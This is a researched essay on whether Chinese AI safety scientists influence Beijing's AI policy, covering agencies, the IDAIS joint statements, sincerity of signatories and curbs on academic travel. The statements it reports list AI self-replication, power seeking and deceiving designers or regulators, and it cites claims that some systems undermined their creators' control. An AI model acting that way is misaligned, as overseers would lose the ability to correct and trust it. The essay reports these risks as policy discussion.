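# Can Chinese scientists' international work on AI safety shape their government's AI policy?

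## Who are these scientists, and who makes AI policy in China?

Around 2020, a small group of prominent Chinese scientists and policy scholars began warning publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes. They worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and especially about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They and foreign colleagues have signed statements asking governments to act. They work under a party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) whose leaders put growth and political control first.

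Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observed that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy discussions than their peers have in the United States. American technology executives dominate the debate in Washington, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics also tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies.

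### The people

Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the group. He was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2004 he returned to China to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he founded the Yao Class, a very selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have started leading AI companies. He now heads Tsinghua's College of AI. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping, the party leader and president, has sent him a public letter of praise.

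Zhang Ya-Qin, an engineer and a former president of the search company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Like Yao, he was a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, where he works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his briefing to the UN Security Council, in which he warned that AI could cause human extinction.

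The computer scientist Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that builds and tests AI models. In his first public appearance as director, in July 2024, he argued for shifting AI research towards safety. The laboratory's main purpose is still to support the Chinese AI industry.

Xue Lan is a policy scholar. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council from outside, and chairs the expert committee on AI governance that works with the science ministry. Zeng is also on that committee.

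Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, not a scientist or career academic. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She is also honorary dean of Xue's institute.

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes Concordia as the most active connector between the two countries' safety communities in Track II dialogue, meaning talks between scholars and former officials rather than governments.

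Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhou are therefore the natural scientists, if computer science and engineering count as natural sciences. Four of the seven people work at Tsinghua, and only Tse works outside state institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. These ties to the state also give the group access to officials. They are insiders who hold a minority view and have a lot to lose.

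### Who decides

The Politburo, the party's top leadership of about two dozen people, and its seven-member Standing Committee set the direction. Below them, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues major development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative for spreading AI through the economy. Neither the Politburo nor the State Council usually works on regulatory detail. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy drawn after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump, attributes almost all AI regulations to the ministries and commissions one level further down.

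| Body | Main business | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content and data | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; companies must file public AI services with it |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and counter-espionage | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads on AI+ |
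| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry | Industrial uses, technical standards, testing; now also ethics review |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research planning and funding | Early ethics principles; advice to the leadership on where the science is going |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Technical standards | Publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework and the tests that support CAC rules |

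The first two bodies deal mainly with control. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and most of the agency's AI rules began as an extension of censorship. The security ministry has grown more vocal about AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He named political rumours, espionage and AI-assisted cyberattacks among the dangers.

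The NDRC and MIIT focus mainly on growth. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China's leaders were alarmed by the gap with the United States and, by Sheehan's account, gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy. They never announced the appointment, and outsiders do not know how the coordination works. The NDRC also has a role in safety. In November 2026 it promised faster legislation covering AI from development to use, according to *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a news report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. In a joint commentary with Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati describes security and development as aims that both compete with and reinforce each other. Each aim has its own agencies, but the division of work between them shifts.

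The science ministry used to handle ethics. Its expert committee, chaired by Xue, issued ethical norms in 2021, and the ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research. A 2023 reorganisation turned the ministry into the office of a party commission on science and technology and narrowed its work to strategy and planning. When the ethics-review rules for AI became a final regulation in 2025, MIIT was in charge. In December 2026 MIIT also proposed a compulsory ethics standard for humanoid robots that would bar them from encouraging emotional dependence, as Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional dependence* reported.

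Several agencies are also involved in setting standards. TC260 belongs to the national standards body but works under the guidance of the CAC. In August 2026, an MIIT vice minister presented the country's nearly 200 key AI standards to the press (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). Three months later, the market regulator said China was leading the development of 78 international AI standards, including some on security and trustworthiness (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

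No single leader below Xi oversees all AI policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the party commission above the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, is responsible for science and planning, though another vice premier, He Lifeng, has a network of his own people inside the NDRC. A fourth leader, Zhang Guoqing, oversees MIIT. Asia Society's analysts think Xi deliberately balances his subordinates' portfolios instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy.

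### Many doors, weaker advice

An expert whom one ministry ignores can try another, and several agencies need outside help. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the staff to assess a frontier model, so it relies on scholars, including those at Xue's institute. Concordia AI has no official rank, but in 2024 it worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an MIIT think tank, to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. Rivalry between agencies can also help experts, because an agency that wants more authority over a new field can strengthen its case by citing a Turing laureate's concerns. This last point is an inference from the agencies' incentives. Outsiders rarely see the bargaining, and Sheehan calls parts of his own map informed speculation.

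The drawbacks of this arrangement are easier to document. Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap", in which officials have the power to stop a model's release but cannot judge the tests, which are run by people without that power. Advisers can also lose influence without anyone rejecting their advice. Xue's committee was linked to the ministry that led on AI ethics, but the drafting of binding rules then moved elsewhere. Proposals that need the consent of several agencies also tend to shrink to what all of them can accept. When safety-minded experts pressed for a national AI safety institute in 2024, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions with no visible staff or budget of its own.

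Documents can likewise lose content as they gain authority. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, compared two versions of TC260's requirements for generative AI. The technical guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but didn't tell them how to test for these. The committee then began turning the guidance into a national standard, which carries more weight, and the first draft left out the long-term risks. Nobody has shown who removed them or why. Drafters may have cut the passage because no company could test against it, rather than because of rivalry between agencies.

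### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security from threats, including threats to the party's rule. For years senior leaders have repeated that China must "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in Sheehan's translation. If they mean safety, they are asking for AI systems that do what their makers intend and that their makers can stop. If they mean security, they want China to command its own AI and nobody to be able to use AI against the state. Sheehan judged from the context that leaders had long meant security.

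The finished national standard is a strong example of *anquan* used in the sense of security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined its requirements, which took effect in November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One of the drafting bodies helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The author, Alex Colville, used the standard to dispute the view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He is right that a Chinese company can pass an *anquan* test without anyone having checked whether its model could escape control. But the standard is weaker evidence about other documents, because *anquan* does not mean the same thing in all of them.

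Context often shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. It listed this alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and covered content control in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear. Other uses of the term refer to more routine problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, describes a state-led *anquan* benchmark for large models that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models produce).

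Sometimes both senses are present and cannot be separated. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the largest models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quoted a spokesperson who cited "the safety and controllability" of the technology and the need to keep AI under human control. Preventing misuse by terrorists is a safety aim that foreign scientists would recognise. The same package covered solar and biomedical technologies in which Chinese companies have an advantage, so a commercial and strategic motive is at least as plausible. The ambiguity helps the scientists present warnings about loss of control in terms the party already approves, but it also lets officials use those terms for other purposes.

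### Four meanings of "shaping policy"

Claims about the scientists' influence often run together four different achievements.

The weakest is to put a risk on the agenda, so that officials feel they must consider it. The evidence for this is speeches, study sessions and mentions in plans. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang warned of unrestrained AI competition, which put the subject on the agenda without committing China to anything. Job losses from AI are at the same stage. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said the topic was under discussion but there was no settled view on it, and noted that it featured far more prominently in TC260's 2025 framework than in the 2024 version.

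Scholars have more influence when they supply the wording of policy. In its 2021 norms, Xue's committee called for AI to remain always under human control, and nearly the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. The similarity suggests a route from scholars to leaders, but foreign texts used similar phrases, and a phrase can be widely repeated without obliging anyone to act.

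Changing a binding rule means that a company must do something that was previously optional or lose permission to operate. In China, this power lies mostly with the CAC, which can keep a model off the market. The second version of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control at length, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a full account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The framework is voluntary, but it would become binding if the standards that TC260 is now drafting from it became part of the tests for filing a model.

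The last possible change is in which dangers developers test for, what they publish, and whether they ever delay a release. A rule is neither necessary for this change nor enough to guarantee it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and ten of them also contributed to the standard that puts socialist values at the top of its list. Signatures are poor evidence of whether the companies have changed what they do. Testers with access to the companies' models before release could provide better evidence, but Asia Society's analysts saw no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with the country's leading laboratories as the American government's testing centre does with American ones.

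## What have these scientists committed to with foreign colleagues, and do they mean it?

The joint work began with individual signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Zeng Yi signed it, as did Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. MIRI notes that Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it showed that Zeng was willing to speak of extinction alongside foreign colleagues, but it committed him to very little because the statement made no specific request of any government.

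### Five meetings and five red lines

More detailed requests came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where scientists and policy experts draft joint statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories among the seven people introduced earlier |
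|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration, audits and shutdown of dangerous models | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI systems | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body, proof of safety, verification | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu, Tse |
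| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at least |

The first statement was already demanding. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives its text and lists its 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to make developers of frontier models submit to independent audits. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that a system would not cross agreed red lines. The signatories wanted any system that did cross one shut down immediately, along with every copy. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety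 research in at least the same proportion.

They left the red lines themselves for the next meeting, in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five and describes the list as incomplete:

- Copying and improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
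- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
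- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities, even if they never use them, and evaluators can in principle test for those abilities before release. The line on power seeking prohibits actions instead, and the word "unduly" does not settle who decides how much power is too much.

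The signatories wanted countries to register large training runs as well as models to enforce the red lines. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also repeated the one-third spending target for developers and government funders. Thirteen people from Chinese institutions and companies signed, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the organisers at IDAIS, but that did not commit them to anything.

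The Venice meeting dealt with how to tell when a red line was about to be crossed. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes the full recommendations. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. A model above a threshold would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the chance of harm is low. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write these. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories also wanted states to develop ways of checking one another's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips. They suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, similar to a doctor's.

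The participants in Shanghai treated deception by AI as a present problem, stating that some existing systems have shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems designed to be safe from the start. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun. Zhou Bowen attended and his laboratory was a partner in the event, but he is not on the list, although two of his researchers are. Zeng is not listed either. An absence could reflect caution, disagreement or a scheduling conflict, and Zeng has continued to speak out since.

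The fifth statement, from London, is the narrowest and most urgent. The signatories expected non-state groups with minimal resources to obtain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay. They wanted these rules in a legal compact because they did not trust voluntary commitments alone. They also asked developers to give vetted defenders early access to the strongest models, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. They called for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and asked developers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*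 (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed.

The signatories' concerns shifted significantly between Beijing and London. In 2024 they objected to AI that helped any "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, which on a plain reading includes governments. In 2026 they warned about non-state actors, and loss of control appeared mainly in the final paragraphs, as a danger the world should prepare for. Washington and Beijing can more easily accept cooperation against terrorists and criminals than limits on their own programmes. The English and Chinese versions of the London text also define non-state actors slightly differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese one, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), covers anyone acting without government authorisation, so a private contractor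 hacking on a state's orders would fall outside it.

### Papers, reports and talks

In May 2024 Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal Science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. They repeated the one-third spending target and argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

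The International AI Safety Report is a weaker commitment. It began after the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain, and it reviews the research without recommending policies. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the senior advisers and Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia AI researcher, in the writing group. China nominated a member of the expert panel that commented on drafts. The list of nominating countries does not include the United States, and no Chinese company is listed among the industry reviewers. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who took part. Yao and Zhang's advisory roles are therefore good evidence that they take the subject seriously, but not that they hold any particular view about it.

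The same is largely true of the Singapore Consensus of 2025, which sets out priorities for technical research. More than 100 experts from eleven countries met to discuss it, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. One priority was better tests for dangerous behaviour, including operating outside human control. Euronews (2025) quoted Xue as arguing for work on these problems with rivals because governments do not want nuclear accidents in hostile countries either.

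Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has discussed military questions that the IDAIS statements don't address. With the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, it held four rounds of Track II talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes two imagined crises the experts worked through. In one, a navy's AI decision-support system mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and there is no agreed procedure for telling the other side. In the other, armed forces use AI-enabled weapons on land, and nobody can say whether the software, the operator or the commander is responsible. The experts recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people have time to judge. They also proposed inviting defence and foreign-policy officials to observe later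 rounds.

Biosecurity has its own Track II channel. In the *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, an American foundation (NTI) and a Chinese arms-control association (CACDA) asked for joint work on biological risks, including those involving both AI and the life sciences.

The most public event was a discussion of existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. Xue and Zeng spoke there with two scientists from Western universities, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the account from Xue's own institute, reports that all four agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and that governments are doing too little. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could jointly develop safety technology and monitor risks. He also spoke favourably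 of China's regulation. As an academic who needs permission to travel, he probably could not have given the warning without the praise.

### Further than Beijing, and not as far

Several of these requests go beyond the government's position, most clearly on sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*), the government insists that companies selling AI abroad respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The Beijing signatories wanted an international audit of whether a country's own rules were good enough. If they were not, its companies would lose access to global markets, so a Chinese developer could be shut out even if it obeyed every Chinese law. In Venice the same people proposed penalties for states that did not meet global standards.

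Chinese regulators already require companies to file public AI services and test them, mostly for content. The scientists want developers to have to prove that a model cannot escape human control, and regulators to be able to refuse approval. A one-third spending rule would bind the state's own research funders.

The positions are closer on misuse. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the annual conference in Shanghai, calls for preventing terrorists and criminal groups from abusing AI and for setting up emergency mechanisms worldwide. A Chinese diplomat would find little to object to in what the London statement says about misuse, except perhaps its request to delay open-weight releases.

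The Oxford, Beijing and London texts and the Venice recommendations contain nothing about censorship, government surveillance or how any country's armed forces use AI. On military AI the scientists have said even less than their government, which at least asks large countries in its initiative to be prudent and responsible. But in February 2026 China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human oversight of AI weapons, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported.

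Other groups have been able to name these subjects. In The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), Nobel laureates, AI experts and former heads of government warned of mass surveillance, the erosion of civil liberties and the premature use of commercial AI in weapons. A few of the Chinese scientists have put their names to texts that raise similar subjects in general terms, without singling out China. The Science paper lists pervasive surveillance and automated warfare among the dangers of AI, and Zeng endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which includes systematic human rights violations in its list of risks.

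Not all of this silence comes from the Chinese side. The foreign signatories accepted it, and the statements don't discuss American military AI either. A text that accused one side would lose half its signatures. The statements therefore cover the dangers that all the participants could safely name, which are probably not all the dangers that worry these scientists.

### Do they believe it?

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for when people misrepresent in public what they privately want or believe, because they fear the consequences of honesty. Outsiders then see a consensus that may not exist. In China this could distort statements about AI in either direction. Scientists might exaggerate their fear of loss of control because the state likes to look responsible abroad, or because foreign colleagues admire such concern. They might also play it down because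 the leadership wants growth and their laboratories depend on it.

A signature is evidence of belief only if believers are more likely to sign than non-believers. If officials had arranged the signature, both would sign, and an outsider could learn nothing from it about what the signer believes. The useful evidence is therefore what scientists would be unlikely to say or do if they were only following instructions or fashion.

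Early statements are useful in this way. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by logogram, traces the views of Huang Tiejun and two other scientists through mostly Chinese-language sources. In 2015, two years before the government published its AI plan, Huang wrote an article about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. He was hopeful, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it would bring angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures against the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). They worried about models nobody can interpret, unreliable hardware and algorithms, and what they called uncontrollable consciousness. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few people anywhere would have praised them for raising these concerns.

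Zeng's two signatures of 2023 also came before Xi announced his global initiative that October. Yao's public record is shorter but steady. He has signed at all five IDAIS meetings, and in July 2024 he spoke about the dangers of advanced AI to officials and executives at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A year later he told a Chinese business outlet that general AI was arriving faster than expected and that, unlike traditional algorithms, it comes with no theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). His concern about guarantees is consistent with a career spent on the mathematics of computation.

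A second test is whether the scientists tell Chinese audiences the same thing. Tsinghua published the Oxford statement on its website in Chinese, naming the Chinese signatories (Tsinghua AIR), and did the same with later statements. Tsinghua AIR's report on Venice, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), keeps the warning that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. The official Chinese version of the Oxford statement is, if anything, stronger than the English. The signatories "believe AI may pose an existential risk" in the English version, but the Chinese wording is that it will pose one. The English asks developers to satisfy regulators about the red lines, and the Chinese makes explicit that they must do so to obtain approval. The Chinese is milder in one phrase, where AI could weaken existing "social mechanisms" rather than "disempower existing institutions".

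Three signatories of the Beijing statement sounded less committed when they spoke unscripted on a public panel in Beijing later in March 2024. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates their remarks. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, said he had heard that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety. Since AI might lead to human extinction, he asked, shouldn't AI safety get 10 or 15 per cent? He raised extinction unprompted and in Chinese, which is some evidence that he means it, but he had just signed a demand for at least a third. Li Hang of ByteDance recalled that when OpenAI released its video model Sora, his first feeling was that his team had to move quickly because competition was so fierce. Xue wanted to encourage open source and thought that people who intend evil will find a way with or without it.

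Spending on safety is harder to fake than statements about it, and the laboratories differ here. Zhou Bowen argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, a principle he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the line it would draw on a graph. His Shanghai laboratory has one of China's largest groups of safety researchers and does much of the country's best testing for dangerous capabilities, in logogram's judgement. Its plans for making AI safe are less convincing. It presents its SafeWork-R1 model as safe by design, but trains it much like any other reasoning model. Huang, at BAAI, has called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, but his laboratory has produced little safety research.

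We can't learn much from counting papers. A commenter on logogram's essay searched a database of research topics and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth of the total. Those the commenter listed were mostly about models that attackers can fool, explainability and safer trial-and-error learning. This work is useful, but most of it has little direct bearing on whether people could stop an AI system that resisted them. The one-tenth cut-off is also arbitrary, and the search would miss a small Chinese group doing important work in a large cluster of mostly foreign papers.

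Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the scientists mean it. Chinese experts generally avoid saying things that conflict with party guidelines, and officials sometimes instruct prominent people to repeat a message. Their public statements may therefore reflect sincerity, obedience or ambition. logogram, who takes the scientists fairly seriously, finds it plausible that some of them, especially those who started talking about safety recently and say little of substance, do so largely to join a global class of far-sighted visionaries. Some also have a commercial interest. The veteran computer scientist Zhang Bo warns about unsafe AI and is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. RealAI's chief executive signed in Beijing and Shanghai.

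The objection works well against a signature but less well against the rest of the record. State permission explains why these scientists can speak, but not why they ask for things the state has not offered, such as foreign audits of Chinese rules. Huang's remarks also seem too muddled to be the work of a propaganda office, and more like his own thinking. In 2025 he made the implausible claim that the pause letter had delayed GPT-5, then argued against a pause by saying that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. The record also includes speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody translates, which would be a strange way to deceive foreigners.

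The case for sincerity is strongest for Zeng and Huang, who took positions before there was much to gain, and good for Yao. It is weak for company executives who signed once. The evidence is mixed for Xue, a policy adviser, and Fu, a former diplomat, who would have professional reasons to attend whatever they believed. Sincerity also doesn't show how much anyone would give up for the cause, since someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still give priority to keeping up with a competitor's video model.

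In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing from Fu Ying's centre, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on which capabilities to test and what evidence to demand before release, with independent checks that do not expose trade secrets. Such a system would make it much less important whether signatories in Beijing or San Francisco meant what they signed.

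### Other Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists do discuss AI risk, although the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel discussion. The IDAIS signatories, however, do not speak for their whole profession.

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, for years saw AI's dangers as immediate rather than long-term. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons and said the real threat was fraud using faked video and audio. He said people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, because nobody could explain or predict what neural networks did. He has since warned that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. But he thinks some loss of control comes with intelligence, since a machine that obeys completely cannot be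 very intelligent.

People who agree on the danger disagree about when it will arrive. Huang has kept to a forecast of general AI around 2045, which leaves two decades to prepare, whereas the London signatories expected existing kinds of systems to cause serious damage within a year. Li Hang suspects that large models may never reproduce some aspects of human intelligence, and he sees China's opportunity in commercial applications. Researchers who think like this can consider catastrophic risk a subject for others without denying it.

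Concern extends beyond the signatories. Zheng Nanning has briefed the Politburo on AI, and his name is on none of the first four IDAIS lists. In July 2025 he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*.

In 2026 a group of Chinese science and technology associations took a different line in its own initiative on AI governance. The initiative made security a baseline requirement for research, but it also repeated Beijing's standard complaints about American policy. It opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", as Xinhua Silk Road reported, and asked for respect for countries' different social systems, according to China Daily's summary.

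## What limits what a scientist in China may say, sign and attend?

Almost all of these scientists work in institutions that the party runs. China's Higher Education Law places the president of a public university under the leadership of its party committee. The committee directs political education, settles major policy questions and decides who heads each school and institute. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue all lead colleges or institutes at Tsinghua, so its party committee could replace them. Outsiders rarely see a committee use this power, so it is hard to say how often it affects what a computer scientist says about AI.

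Scientists' positions outside the university also limit what they say, sign and attend. MIRI lists Xue, Zeng and Yao among the leaders of CnAISDA, and they would probably lose those roles if they embarrassed the government.

Control through money and recognition is also usually invisible, but in March 2026 it was public. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had published a rule that appeared to shut out Chinese organisations on an American sanctions database. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for scientific societies, responded in its *Statement* (2026) by ending funding for trips to that year's conference and barring applicants for its project money from presenting papers accepted there as their representative work. NeurIPS withdrew the rule after four days and apologised, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation*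 (2026) describes a continued boycott, with some Chinese scientists refusing to help review papers. CAST is one of several funders, and it did not forbid anyone to attend.

### Approval to travel, or to log in

Since 2016 the education ministry has required academics to get their university's approval for all foreign trips and collaborations, according to NPR's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences* (2022). This is the restriction that matters most for international dialogues. In September 2020 universities began applying the same requirement to online events held by international organisations. Guidance from the party and the State Council in 2016 made travel easier in one respect. It exempted academics' research trips from the quotas that limit officials' travel, so a university can approve any number of trips, though each one still needs approval.

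Universities did not enforce the online rule widely until 2022, when at least five scholars in China were unable to join online sessions of the Association for Asian Studies conference. Four people with direct knowledge told NPR that security officers and education officials had intervened. Police visited another scholar after an online talk and questioned them for hours, partly because they considered the paper's title "incorrect". The paper did not discuss Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights or any other subject the authorities normally treat as sensitive. Speakers on a separate panel withdrew for "medical reasons" after university administrators told them to cancel.

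These few cases come from one conference, and Beijing had already sanctioned a member of one of the association's councils the year before. A computer scientist with government posts probably gets permission more easily than a young historian. But officials in 2022 only had to start enforcing an old rule to stop people from attending.

Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, scientists whose work gives them access to state secrets need a second official approval to leave the country, and this restriction can continue for a period after they change jobs. State bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they became known. A ministry's unpublished evaluation of an AI model could qualify.

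China's data rules are looser for academics than their reputation suggests. Anyone who wants to send "important data" abroad, meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, needs a security assessment from the CAC. Since March 2024, the CAC has exempted data produced through academic cooperation if it includes neither important data nor personal information. A Chinese laboratory can probably share test questions for chatbots without difficulty, but results showing how well a model helps someone make a pathogen could count as important data and require an assessment.

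Export controls could become the more serious obstacle to joint safety work. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who advise Chinese companies, tell clients to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They name AI researchers among the staff who should take particular care. If the Commerce Ministry adopts the controls on 23 AI technologies that it proposed in October 2026, a scientist at a leading laboratory would have to consider whether telling foreign colleagues how a model was built and tested could count as such a transfer. The Venice recommendations on checking other countries' claims depend on such disclosures.

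### Exit bans in the written law

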